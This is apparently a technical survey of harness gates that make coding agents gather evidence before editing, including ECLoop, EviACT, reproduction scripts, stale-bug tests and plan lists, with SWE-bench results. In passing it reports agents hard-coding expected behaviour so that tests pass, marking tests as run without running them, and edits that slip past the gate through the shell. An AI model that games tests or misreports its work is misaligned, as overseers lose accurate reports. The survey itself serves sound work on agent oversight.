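A condition applies when the action is of type bᵢ and affects vᵢ. The action may proceed when Uₜ(aₜ), the set of unmet conditions that apply to it, is empty. An unmet condition about tests therefore stays in the global gap but does not block an edit. Reads, searches and diagnostic commands always run.

If the action-specific gap is not empty, ECLoop holds the action and sends the missing conditions to the agent. It does this up to three times for the same target. If the agent tries again without meeting the conditions, ECLoop lets the action through and records which ones were unmet. Without such a limit, one badly drafted condition could trap an agent for good. In simplified Python, the gate looks like this:

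```python
holds = {}                              # target -> holds so far

def handle(action, conditions, trajectory):
    if not is_commitment(action):
        return run(action)
    conditions += ground_now(action)    # e.g. callers of the edited function
    events = observe(trajectory)
    gap = [c for c in conditions
           if applies(c, action) and not satisfied(c, events)]
    if gap:
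        key = target(action)
        if holds.get(key, 0) < 3:
            holds[key] = holds.get(key, 0) + 1
            return refuse(gap)          # tells the agent what is missing
        record_release(action, gap)
    return run(action)
```

### The `parse_date` run with this gate

The global gap includes `due_label` from the start, so an agent that follows it would open `report.py` before proposing any change. In this version of the run, the agent ignores the list until the gate stops it.

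| Step | What the agent does | Missing for this action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposes to overwrite `dates.py` from memory | φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ | Held |
| 2 | Reads `dates.py` | Not checked | Runs and meets φ₁ |
| 3 | Calls `parse_date("")` from the shell | Not checked | Fails with a `ValueError` and meets φ₃ |
| 4 | Proposes an edit that returns `None` for blank text | φ₂ | Held |
| 5 | Reads `report.py` | Not checked | Runs and meets φ₂ |
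| 6 | Repeats the edit from step 4 | Nothing | Runs |
| 7 | Changes `due_label` to print "no date" when it gets `None` | Nothing | Runs |
| 8 | Submits | φ₄ | Held |
| 9 | Runs `test_dates.py` | Not checked | Runs and meets φ₄ |
| 10 | Submits | Nothing | The run ends |

The read-before-edit rule would have allowed the edit at step 4, because the agent had just read `dates.py`. ECLoop holds the edit until the agent has seen `report.py`. But the agent can still meet all four conditions and submit a patch that breaks the report if it reads `report.py`, overlooks the line that catches the `ValueError`, and skips step 7.

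### How the conditions go wrong

ECLoop uses the agent's own model to draft the conditions. A model that tends to forget callers when it edits may also forget them when it drafts the conditions, leaving φ₂ off the list. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using a stronger or independent model to draft the conditions, but they did not test one. They also write in their limitations that the agent's model assesses the evidence gap, which conflicts with their description of fixed rules that call no model. If a model does judge any part of the gap, the gate has the same weakness there.

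A vague issue can produce conditions that are irrelevant or leave out something important. ECLoop drops conditions it can't check, which protects the agent from impossible demands, but a pointless condition that it can check may still use up several turns before the gate stops blocking the agent. Dropping conditions can also remove a useful one. Python programs often choose a function at run time, for example by looking up its name in a dictionary, and a call graph built from the source can miss such calls. If `report.py` found its date parser that way, the analysis might not list `due_label` as a caller, and the gate would allow the edit at step 4.

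Edits made through the shell can also escape this gate. This matters in mini-swe-agent, one of the two harnesses Xu and colleagues used, because it gives the model only a shell. ECLoop parses shell commands, but they don't report how many edits it misses. Comparing file hashes before and after each action, as the experiments in *Before the First Edit?* (2026) do, could show how many.

### The trial on SWE-bench Verified

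Xu and colleagues ran all 500 tasks with GPT-5-mini and with MiniMax-M2.5 at high reasoning effort. Each model worked in mini-swe-agent v2, a small research harness, and in Codex CLI, where the gate ran as a hook. The runs with and without ECLoop used the same model, prompt, tools and harness.

| Harness and model | Resolve rate without ECLoop | With ECLoop | Gain in points | Newly solved | Newly broken | Change in tokens |
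|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | 11.8 | 68 | 9 | −12.1% |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | 4.8 | 33 | 9 | −6.2% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% | 10.4 | 68 | 16 | −5.4% |
| Codex CLI, MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% | 5.0 | 35 | 10 | −1.4% |

Newly solved tasks failed in the baseline run and passed with ECLoop, while newly broken tasks passed in the baseline run and failed with ECLoop. The weaker model gained more points, but it also had more baseline failures to fix. ECLoop removed 26.9% of the baseline's failures for GPT-5-mini in mini-swe-agent, 17.4% for GPT-5-mini in Codex CLI, and 19.8% for MiniMax-M2.5 in both harnesses.

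*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the resolve rate from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run was chosen. The two gains for MiniMax-M2.5 fall within that range, so they could be due to chance. However, all four gains were significant in a paired test, which looks only at tasks whose result changed, and a split of 33 to 9 would be very unlikely if the gate had no effect. Those counts give a rough 95% interval of 2 to 7 points for the 4.8-point gain, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

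The gate may not have caused all the broken tasks, because results can also change between runs of the same model. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a web-development benchmark, 11.5% of tasks flipped between pass and fail across two runs of the same model at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimize randomness. In Xu and colleagues' comparison for MiniMax-M2.5 in mini-swe-agent, 8.4% of tasks changed. A second baseline run might also have failed some of the nine broken tasks and passed some of the 33 newly solved ones.

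Xu and colleagues say the tasks broke because agents used up their three holds, after which ECLoop released an edit without enough evidence and the patch was wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because the baseline had no gate, released every edit immediately, and still solved these tasks. The holds may have steered the agent away from a good edit, or the baseline may have solved the tasks by luck.

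The token savings include the call that drafts the conditions. In money they are small, at most $2.42 over 500 tasks, because GPT-5-mini in mini-swe-agent cost only $23.60 for the whole benchmark without ECLoop. Xu and colleagues suggest that the gate saves more when the baseline wastes more work on failing runs. Within each harness, the weaker model saved more. But GPT-5-mini in Codex CLI had the lowest baseline success rate and still saved a smaller share than MiniMax-M2.5 in mini-swe-agent, which had the highest. The data include no running times, so they don't show whether the holds make users wait longer.

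The trial covers two models and one Python benchmark, on which much stronger models now have less room to improve. Claude Opus 5 had resolved 97.0% of SWE-bench Verified with mini-swe-agent by September 1, 2026, according to the archived leaderboard of Vals AI, a company that runs public benchmarks. Fixing a fifth of its failures would add only three tasks, which a trial of 500 tasks could not distinguish from chance. The score is probably also due in part to models having seen the tasks, given the defective tasks that OpenAI's audit found. A fresh benchmark would be a better way to look for an effect in current models.

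### Counting unverified actions

Xu and colleagues don't report how many actions went unverified, but ECLoop already collects some of the data needed to count them. It tracks holds to enforce the limit and records every release along with the unmet conditions. The paper gives neither total, so readers can't tell whether agents usually met the conditions after one hold or often went through all three holds without meeting them.

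The baseline also needs a count of the edits and submissions that violate the drafted conditions. A researcher could get this by applying the conditions to the baseline trajectories without blocking anything. The count would miss problems the conditions don't cover, such as an edit that depended on a caller nobody listed, but it would still test the gate's purpose more directly than the resolve rate does.

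Until someone runs that count, another explanation remains possible. ECLoop gives the agent a list of code to look at, and the list might help it find the bug even if it was never going to edit too early. The gate would then raise the resolve rate mainly by guiding the agent's research.

### Which parts of ECLoop matter

Xu and colleagues measured the effects of the list and the gate separately by removing one part at a time. They ran GPT-5-mini in mini-swe-agent on a random sample of 100 tasks.

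| Version | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Full ECLoop | 68 |
| Without guidance (the agent no longer sees the global gap) | 63 |
| Without the commitment check (nothing blocks an action) | 58 |
| Without updates to the evidence record after each observation | 59 |
| With a natural-language summary in place of structured conditions | 58 |

The agent solved ten fewer tasks without the block and five fewer without the list. This suggests that the gate does more than give the agent a research plan. Its advantage over guidance is uncertain, though, because the sample is only 100 tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found standard deviations above 1.5 points on the full 500 tasks. If noise scales with sample size in the usual way, the standard deviation is about 3.4 points on 100 tasks and 4.7 for the difference between two runs. The loss of five tasks is then about one standard deviation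 and the loss of ten about two. The order of the two middle results depends on a single task.

A free-text summary gives the harness nothing definite to check against the trajectory. That may be why the summary version solved no more tasks than the version without the commitment check, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

Xu and colleagues also compared ECLoop with Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which the model reviews and revises its own patch, here up to three times. In mini-swe-agent, Self-Refine lowered the resolve rate from 56.2% to 54.8% for GPT-5-mini and from 75.8% to 74.0% for MiniMax-M2.5. Xu and colleagues take this as confirmation that reviewing a patch afterwards cannot make up for decisions made on too little evidence, but the comparison can't support so broad a conclusion. The drops are seven and nine tasks out of 500, which is within ordinary run-to-run noise.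 Self-Refine also differs from ECLoop in two ways: the model reviews the patch after writing it, and it has no list of code it must inspect. A late review that required the model to open the callers might do better.

### Gates that are the same for every task

A harness can avoid drafting conditions by using the same checks for every bug. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EviACT*, take this approach with a repair system that works in fixed stages:

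1. EviACT runs tests that trigger the bug and saves the error output. On SWE-bench, the model writes these tests from the issue.
2. A program matches names and line numbers in that output against an index of the repository. It follows calls, imports and inheritance from the matches, and selects three pieces of code as suspects. The agent may read nearby code but must keep its patch within the suspects.
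3. The compile gate rejects a patch that is malformed, doesn't apply cleanly or fails a syntax or build check.
4. The test gate reruns the tests from step 1. Only if they pass does EviACT run the full regression suite.

If patches keep failing the tests, EviACT returns to step 2 and chooses suspects again. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it did so on about 15% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, and then solved 24% of those.

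Meng and colleagues write each check as a triple (e, c, a), where e is a piece of evidence, such as an error log, c(e) is the check on it, and a is a limit on what the next stage may do. A check that only advises the agent has e and c but no a. ECLoop's conditions fit this scheme, with the hold as the limit, but a model chooses the evidence for each task. In EviACT, the kinds of evidence are fixed and their contents vary with the bug.

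The `parse_date` task shows the difference. EviACT's test calls `parse_date("")` and fails, and the error output names the function. The program then follows the call graph to `due_label`, which would probably be among the three suspects in such a small repository, so the agent has a good chance of noticing the caller. But if the agent changes only `parse_date`, the patch compiles, the test passes, and the regression suite also passes unless it covers a blank date in the report. No gate requires the agent to read `due_label`. If `parse_date` had forty callers, most of them could not be among the three suspects. However, EviACT always tests the patch, while ECLoop requires a test run only if the drafting model lists one.

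Meng and colleagues compared EviACT with mini-swe-agent on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, limiting both to 45 minutes and 56 tool calls. EviACT resolved 75.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 65.6% for mini-swe-agent, and 81.0% of SWE-bench Lite, compared with 66.3%. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Live, which uses recent issues that models are less likely to have been trained on, EviACT resolved 44.0% and mini-swe-agent 25.0%. The lead was largest on these newest tasks, which fits the idea that gates help more when a model can't rely on memory, but Live also differs from the other sets in its repositories and difficulty.

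However, the baseline may be too weak to show how much EviACT adds. Vals AI lists 96.4% on SWE-bench Verified for mini-swe-agent with a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro labelled 0813, about 31 points above the score in Meng and colleagues' rerun. The model version, the cap on tool calls or other settings might explain the gap. Even with Claude Opus 5.5, EviACT reached only 82.6%.

The trial in EviACT avoids this problem because every version uses the same model and limits. Meng and colleagues ran each version three times on all 300 Lite tasks.

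| Version of EviACT | Mean resolve rate |
|---|---|
| No checks | 68.3% |
| Selection of suspects only | 70.3% |
| Compile gate only | 75.5% |
| Test gate only | 75.2% |
| All checks, as advice | 72.7% |
| All checks, enforced | 81.0% |

In the advisory version, the agent received the same suspects, compiler messages and test results, but nothing stopped it from moving on. Enforcement added 8.3 points (95% interval 5.7 to 11.1) and lowered the mean cost per task from $0.034 to $0.01. This is stronger evidence for blocking than ECLoop's ablation, because the comparison used three times as many tasks and ran each version three times. Enforcing only the compile gate or only the test gate also did better than offering all the checks as advice.

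Lite suits EviACT's design because it includes only issues whose official fix changes a single file. A complete `parse_date` fix changes two, so that issue could not be a Lite task. Meng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs across four benchmarks and found that 45% failed because the suspects did not include the code that needed fixing. Restricting where the agent may edit does harm when the selection is wrong.

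Like Xu and colleagues, Meng and colleagues measured task success but did not count unverified actions. They inspected 100 patches that had passed all the tests and judged 78 correct. Another 12 lacked a general fix, for example because they hard-coded the expected behaviour, and the researchers could not judge the other 10.

No trial compares task-specific conditions with fixed ones on the same model. A harness could use both by blocking each edit until the agent has viewed the function and its direct callers, and letting the model add further conditions. The harness would then find `due_label` from the call graph even if the model's conditions left out callers. For a function with hundreds of callers, the fixed requirement would need a limit, such as a few callers from different modules, or the agent would fill its context reading them.

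## Requiring the agent to reproduce the bug first

A reproduction script shows an agent whether the reported bug occurs. EviACT begins every repair by running tests that trigger the bug, and ECLoop can make such a run one of its conditions. Many other agents write reproduction scripts without a gate that requires them to. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), a survey of systems submitted to SWE-bench, lists several that have the model write a reproduction test from the issue. One of them, ByteDance's MarsCode Agent, gives the job to a separate agent. According to *ReProAgent* (2026), general coding agents usually treat these tests as a by-product and do little to check that they match the reported bug.

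### The procedure

1. Write a short script that uses the program the way the person who reported the bug did.
2. Run it on the unchanged code and confirm that it fails for the reason the issue gives.
3. Edit the source code.
4. Run the script again and confirm that it now passes.
5. Delete the script, or turn it into a regression test.

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) includes a prompt with similar steps. The reproduction script must use the project's public interface, such as a command or a documented function, and may not use its test helpers. Before writing the script, the model must name two places where the fix might belong. It must also justify each assertion with an observation, the project's specification or the buggy code's output.

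A script for the `parse_date` bug could look like this:

```python
# reproduce.py
import sys
from datetime import date
from dates import parse_date

if parse_date("2026-03-01") != date(2026, 3, 1):
    sys.exit(4)                # an ordinary date fails, so something else is wrong
try:
    result = parse_date("")
except ValueError:
    sys.exit(3)                # the crash the user reported
sys.exit(0 if result is None else 4)
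```

Exit code 3 means the script found the reported bug, and 0 means the function behaves as the user asked. The script avoids code 1 because Python exits with 1 after any uncaught exception. If 1 stood for the bug, a missing package would look like a successful reproduction.

The call with an ordinary date checks that the function works at all. *XAgent* (2026) does this with a separate reference script, which is nearly identical to the reproduction script but uses an input that should work. If the reference script fails, or the reproduction script doesn't show the expected error, the agent uses the results to rewrite both scripts.

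When the script passes after the edit, the agent can check that the edit is the reason by running the script again on the old code. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* does this with `git stash`, which sets uncommitted changes aside, and `git stash pop`, which restores them. By default, `git stash` leaves new files in place, so the script is still there to run, but so is any new source file that is part of the fix. The command also sets aside the user's own uncommitted work. A harness can avoid both problems by running the script in two separate copies of the repository, one with the agent's patch and one without.

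### Reproductions that prove nothing

A script can fail on the old code without having reproduced anything, and each kind of invalid reproduction needs its own check.

| Fault | Example | What the harness can check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong error | The script misspells `parse_date` and fails on import | Whether the error's type and message match the issue |
| Missing dependency | A package that the project needs is not installed | Whether the run reached the suspected code before it failed |
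| Stand-in for the real code | The script defines its own `parse_date` and tests that | Which of the project's lines ran |
| No bug triggered | The script tries only well-formed dates | Whether the script fails on the old code |
| The agent's own guess | The script expects today's date for blank text | Whether each expected value has a basis in the issue |

A harness may need a model to check the error, since this partly requires reading the issue, but it can check mechanically where a run failed. *SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a generated test only if it fails with an assertion or an exception after reaching the code that the model has linked to the bug. It discards tests that fail earlier because of a missing dependency or a faulty setup.

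*AgentBug-Smith* (2026) reproduces bugs in agent harnesses. It requires each test to import and run the real implementation instead of a mock that imitates it. The system can also revise the environment, because rewriting the test doesn't help if the wrong packages are installed. A harness should therefore report a missing package as a setup problem, or the agent may spend several turns rewriting a correct script.

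*WitnessGym* (2026), a Java benchmark that asks agents to write tests exposing a planted bug, has rules that a program can enforce. The test must compile and expose the bug under a fixed command. The agent gets three attempts and may not change production code or build files. The ban on changing production code is worth copying, since an agent could otherwise "reproduce" a bug by breaking the code.

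The hardest fault to detect is a test that encodes the agent's own misunderstanding of the issue. The agent can write a script that fails on the old code and a patch that passes the script, and both will be wrong in the same way. In a pilot experiment, Guo and colleagues ran three specialised test generators on 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and classified the resulting tests. All the tests failed on the original code, but 30, 50 or 58 of the 100, depending on the generator, also failed on the official fix. Such a test either expects the wrong behaviour or fails for an unrelated reason.

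In ordinary use there is no official fix to compare with. The harness can instead require a written basis for each expected value, as *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* does, or have another model derive the expected behaviour from the issue without seeing the patch. Either method would probably catch an invented rule, such as returning today's date for blank text, but they don't help much when the issue is ambiguous.

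### Bugs that someone has already fixed

A reproduction attempt can also show that there is nothing to fix. Bug reports go stale when a developer fixes the problem under another report or in a parallel change. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice that a report is stale.

Gloaguen and colleagues' benchmark, FixedBench, consists of 200 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks with the official fix already in place. The agent receives the original issue, and the correct response is to leave the code alone, which they call abstaining. Changes to tests, comments and documentation don't count against the agent, but any other code change does. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B, each in its maker's harness (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI or Qwen Code).

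Given only the issue text, the agents made unneeded edits in 35 to 65% of cases, depending on the model. They did so even though the tests ran without trouble and the fix was the project's latest commit.

Gloaguen and colleagues then compared four prompts on two of the models. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent correctly left the code alone, with 95% margins of roughly 4 to 7 points.

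| Prompt | What the agent receives | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | The issue text only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit | A request to edit the codebase to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce | The issue, then instructions to reproduce it, fix it and verify the fix | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Abstain or Fix | The same, but if the issue is no longer present, "report that and don't make changes" | 80.5% | 88.5% |

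Telling the agent to reproduce the bug made no difference to Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini significantly worse. Giving the agent permission to stop instead raised Sonnet's rate by 15 points over the Reproduce prompt and GPT-5.4 mini's by 41. The rate for GPT-5.3 Codex in Sorcar, an open-source harness, also rose, from 57.6% with the issue alone to 83.5% with Abstain or Fix.

The actions in Sonnet's runs help explain why. Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label these actions. Measured against their own labels on 50 runs, its precision was 80.5% and its recall 75.0%, so the percentages below are approximate.

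| Share of Sonnet 4.6's runs | Issue | Reproduce | Abstain or Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to reproduce the bug before editing | 42.5% | 70.0% | 81.5% |
| Recognised that the bug was already fixed | 68.0% | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Left the code alone | 65.0% | 65.5% | 80.5% |

The Reproduce prompt changed the agent's behaviour, although about 30% of runs still didn't follow it. The agent also recognised more often that the bug was gone, doing so in 79.5% of runs. But it left the code alone in only 65.5%, so in at least 14% of runs it edited the code after recognising this. The prompt tells the agent to reproduce the issue and then fix it, which leaves no obvious way to succeed without an edit.

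These labels also come closer than the resolve rate to counting unverified actions. Given only the issue, Sonnet made unneeded edits in 70 of the 200 runs, and it had reproduced the bug before editing in only 30.0% of those 70. Most of these runs (87.1%) included a fix for a similar problem that the issue didn't describe, and 47.1% included an edit that didn't change the code's behavior. The agent had looked at the project's history in 31.4% of the runs with unneeded edits and in 63.8% of the runs in which it left the code alone. A harness could therefore show the agent recent commits to the relevant files before it starts, which takes much less work than reproducing the bug.

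When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the project's history and had the agent install the packages itself, the rates with the issue alone fell to 50.0% for Sonnet and 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. With the Abstain or Fix prompt, they were higher, at 72.9% and 85.0%. The prompt also did not measurably reduce how often the agents fixed ordinary bugs. Sonnet resolved 72.5% of the unfixed versions with the prompt and 72.0% without it, while GPT-5.4 mini resolved 65.5% with it and 60.8% without it.

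More reasoning didn't help much. When given only the issue, GPT-5.4 mini left the code unchanged in 61.5% of tasks at low effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high. The rise was not statistically significant. The main experiment, also at extra high effort, gave 60.5%, so two runs at the same setting differed by more than the low and extra high runs did.

Anyone who borrows these prompts should change the instruction, found in both, to verify that "the reproduction now fails" after the fix. It means that the reproduction can no longer trigger the bug, but if the script signals the bug by failing, as `reproduce.py` does, the agent needs to see the script pass.

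### Bugs that someone has half fixed

Permission to stop causes a different problem when the existing fix is wrong or incomplete, because the agent may stop when it should edit the code. For 150 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues applied a faulty patch written by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, and gave the agent the original issue.

| Model and prompt | Wrongly left the code alone | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
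| Sonnet 4.6, Issue | 70.7% | 8.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Abstain or Fix | 81.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Issue | 77.3% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Abstain or Fix | 93.6% | 2.9% |

The faulty patches caused most of the fall in resolve rate. On the same tasks without them, Sonnet resolved 27.3% and GPT-5.4 mini 24.4%. The Abstain or Fix prompt then made both models more likely to accept the faulty patch, but it lowered the resolve rate only slightly further because the rate was already low.

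Even when given only the issue, both models left broken code unchanged more often than correct code (70.7% versus 65.0% for Sonnet, and 77.3% versus 60.5% for GPT-5.4 mini). The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but it suggests that the agents often judged the code by whether it contained a plausible fix.

A narrow reproduction script would lead to the same mistake. Suppose a colleague has already added a check to `parse_date` that returns `None` when the text is exactly `""`. The function still crashes on a string of spaces, because `.strip()` turns it into an empty string after the check. `reproduce.py` tries only `""` and exits with 0, so the agent reports the bug as fixed. A gate can reduce this risk by asking for one script per case in the issue and giving the agent a legitimate way to finish without an edit:

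```python
def before_first_source_edit(scripts):
    runs = [execute(script) for script in scripts]
    for run in runs:
        if run.exit_code not in (0, 3):
            return refuse(f"{run.script} failed for another reason: {run.error}")
    if all(run.exit_code == 0 for run in runs):
        return refuse("No script shows the bug. Try the other cases in the issue. "
                      "If they work too, finish without changing the code.")
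    return allow()
```

The gate applies only before the first source edit. Once the agent has fixed the bug, the scripts should pass, and the agent may still need to change other files. The agent must always be able to create and edit the scripts. Because it also chooses their exit codes, the harness should separately confirm that each script ran the project's code.

This gate needs an exception for tasks that don't involve a failure, such as renaming a function or adding a feature. It would also block the agent on bugs it can't trigger in its environment, such as those that appear only on another operating system. ECLoop's limit of three holds would work here too. Gloaguen and colleagues tested prompts, not gates, and they don't resolve how to stop needless edits without making agents accept half-finished fixes.

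### SWE-Doctor

Guo and colleagues found the same narrowness while trying to improve patches. They started with mini-swe-agent, which already tries to reproduce the bug before it edits. In the pilot with 100 bugs, they replaced that step with each of the three test generators, using GPT-5.4 throughout. The original agent resolved 74 bugs, and the versions with specialised tests resolved 71, 71 and 73. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they give no sign that better test generators help.

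Even tests that passed on the official fix barely helped. In one Django task, the admin site displayed Chinese text in JSON fields as escape codes. The bug affected an editable form and a read-only page, which use different code. The generated test covered only the form, so the agent fixed the form, saw the test pass and submitted a patch that left the read-only page broken.

SWE-Doctor therefore changes both the tests and how the agent uses them:

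1. A model breaks the issue into separate requirements, such as an expected output or a compatibility rule, and writes a test for each.
2. A debugging agent runs each test under a debugger, looks at the values of variables, and works back from the failure to the code that probably caused it. It records the suspected location, how the failure spread and a suggested fix. If it tries to conclude before it has observed the running program, SWE-Doctor rejects the conclusion.
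3. An unmodified mini-swe-agent writes the patch with these records in its prompt. The prompt also asks it to check every requirement before it submits.

The harness enforces only the rule in step 2, and that rule restricts the diagnosis, not the edit. If the debugging agent never collects any runtime evidence, SWE-Doctor falls back on the ordinary mini-swe-agent workflow, which can edit without a reproduction.

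Guo and colleagues tested the system on 436 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and 107 Python bugs from the harder SWE-bench Pro.

| Model | Verified, mini-swe-agent | Verified, SWE-Doctor | Pro, mini-swe-agent | Pro, SWE-Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 77.5% | 55.1% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67.4% | 70.0% | 44.9% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.6% | 75.5% | 45.8% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.2% | 77.3% | 57.9% | 58.9% |
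| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 75.5% | 78.2% | 48.6% | 57.9% |

On Verified, each gain is small enough that run-to-run variation could explain it, although all five differences are in the same direction. The Pro gains are larger, except for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which solved one more bug out of 107. In five repeated runs on 50 Pro bugs with GPT-5.4 mini, SWE-Doctor averaged 54.0% and mini-swe-agent averaged 42.4%, with standard deviations of about 2 points, so the gain for that model is probably real.

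Removing the debugging step from one run on 50 Pro bugs lowered the success rate from 56% to 48%, or four bugs. The whole difference came from bugs whose tests also failed on the official fix. A faulty test seems more useful for inspecting the running program than as a target for the patch. The extra work raised the average cost per bug from $0.23 to $0.43 on Verified and from $0.52 to $0.64 on Pro. Guo and colleagues measured task success and did not count edits made without evidence.

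### Running the script with and without the patch

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a search procedure that uses reproduction to decide which patch to accept. For each bug, the procedure tries up to eight combinations of a location and a repair approach. It runs the agent's own reproduction on the repository with each candidate patch applied, and again with the patch reverted.

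| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Fails without the patch, passes with it, runs the changed lines, and existing tests still pass | 1.2 |
| Fails without the patch and passes with it, but one of the other two checks is missing | 1.0 |
| Passes with the patch, and the other run gives no verdict | 0.3 |
| No usable result | 0 |
| Passes both with and without the patch | 0, and the search abandons that location |

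A score of 1.0 or more can end the search. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, the procedure resolved 264 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (52.8%). Eight attempts per task without this check resolved 234 (46.8%) and took about twice as many agent steps. When Mohsin and colleagues removed the comparison with the reverted repository, the rate fell to 47.4%, so that comparison accounts for most of the gain. They caution that a script that goes from failing to passing shows only that the patch affected the behaviour the script measures.

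Their training experiments suggest that reproducing the bug first is not enough. On SWE-bench Verified, the untrained model reproduced the bug first in 94.4% of runs but resolved only 31.9% of the tasks held out from training. Training it on weighted examples of earlier runs raised the resolve rate to 35.2%, while the reproduce-first rate fell to 92.1%. On SWE-bench Lite, the untrained model reproduced the bug first in only 15.7% of runs. Lite and Verified draw on the same 12 projects, so the prompt or the way the researchers detected a reproduction may explain much of that gap.

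A further stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for reproducing the bug first, with a weight of 0.2, compared with 3.0 for a correct patch and 1.0 for a test that rejected faulty patches. The resolve rate rose to 43.0%. Before training, the model's typical test contained no assertions, so it could fail only if the program crashed. After training, it contained 11. Among patches that the model's tests accepted, the share that were correct rose from 23.5% to 41.7% over the two stages, so most accepted patches were still wrong.

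Mohsin and colleagues also ran the untrained model with eight different opening instructions. At least one of the eight attempts passed the hidden tests on 305 of the 500 tasks, more than any single instruction solved. An agent could match that total only if it knew which patch to choose. Still, the result suggests that imposing one workflow on every task, such as reproducing the bug first, would lose some tasks that another approach would solve.

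### What debugging leaves in the patch

Agents that write scripts and add print statements could leave them behind in the final patch. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) measured how often this happens in 6,728 successful SWE-bench Verified runs by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI. They split each patch into blocks of changed lines and traced each block to the step that last wrote to it. They then reverted one block at a time, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

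Their example also involves a `parse_date` that crashes on an empty string. The agent submits the fix, a type check and a debug message left over from its investigation, and a renamed variable. Only reverting the fix makes the tests fail, so the other three changes are unnecessary.

In the real runs, about 11% of an average patch's code blocks were unneeded, but few of these came from debugging. Of 3,987 unneeded blocks, 83% came from steps that wrote the fix, 11% from later revisions of the fix, and 154 (3.9%) from steps in which the agent was exploring, reproducing the bug or probing the code. These 154 blocks were concentrated in 55 patches. The debugging share was similar (3.7%) on DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five languages.

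Cleaning up after a reproduction is therefore a small problem, at least in successful runs, the only ones Goel and colleagues examined. Their method may slightly understate it, because it counts a debugging line as part of the fix if the agent revised that line while fixing the bug. A model also assigned the step labels, and a second model agreed with 84.4% of them. A harness can remove most of what remains by having the agent write its scripts in a temporary directory and listing any new files before submission.

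Debugging steps left far more in test files, where 4,676 blocks were regression tests that the agents had written before the fix, which may be worth keeping. But of the patches that changed tests, only 8.7% came from runs in which a test failed before the fix and passed afterwards, and in 52.0% the agent wrote all the surviving tests after its last necessary code edit. A test that has never failed may not detect the bug. Before accepting a new regression test, the harness can run it with the source changes reverted and reject it if it passes.

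## Asking for a plan before the work starts

An agent that has reproduced a bug may still edit the wrong code. Many harnesses therefore ask for a plan, partly to encourage the agent to inspect before it acts. A harness can keep a to-do list in the model's input throughout the run. It can withhold the editing tools until the agent has presented a plan. It can also require the plan to list the functions that will change, then check the finished edits against that list. These practices have different effects on how much the agent inspects.

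### A to-do list that stays in view

Fan and colleagues' harness has a tool called `update_plan`, and its system prompt tells the model to call it before doing anything else on any task of about three or more steps. If the model has no plan on the first turn, a reminder repeats the instruction. Each call sends the complete plan as a list, which replaces the previous one. Every item has a description and a status (pending, in progress or completed), and the model must keep exactly one item in progress.

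Before each later turn, the harness adds the current list to the end of the model's input, so the list is still there after the harness shortens the history. It doesn't store these copies in the history, so they don't pile up.

For the `parse_date` bug, the first list might be "read `dates.py`", "return `None` for blank text" and "run the tests". The agent writes the list before opening any file, so the list can't mention `due_label`. The prompt tells the model to add tasks as it discovers them, but nothing makes it search for callers. The tool also doesn't compare the list with the trajectory, so the agent can mark "run the tests" as completed without running them.

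### What the list changed

Fan and colleagues ran every task with and without the tool, its prompts and the list, keeping the rest of the harness the same.

| Model | Benchmark | Solved without list | Solved with list | Cost per task without list | Cost per task with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | SWE-bench Verified | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | SWE-bench Verified | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
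| Nemotron-3 550B | SWE-bench Verified | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | SWE-bench Verified | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |
| Nemotron-3 30B | Terminal-Bench | 9.0% | 13.5% | $0.08 | $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | Terminal-Bench | 28.1% | 28.1% | $0.38 | $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | Terminal-Bench | 46.1% | 44.9% | $2.52 | $2.43 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | Terminal-Bench | 39.3% | 37.1% | $3.71 | $2.22 |

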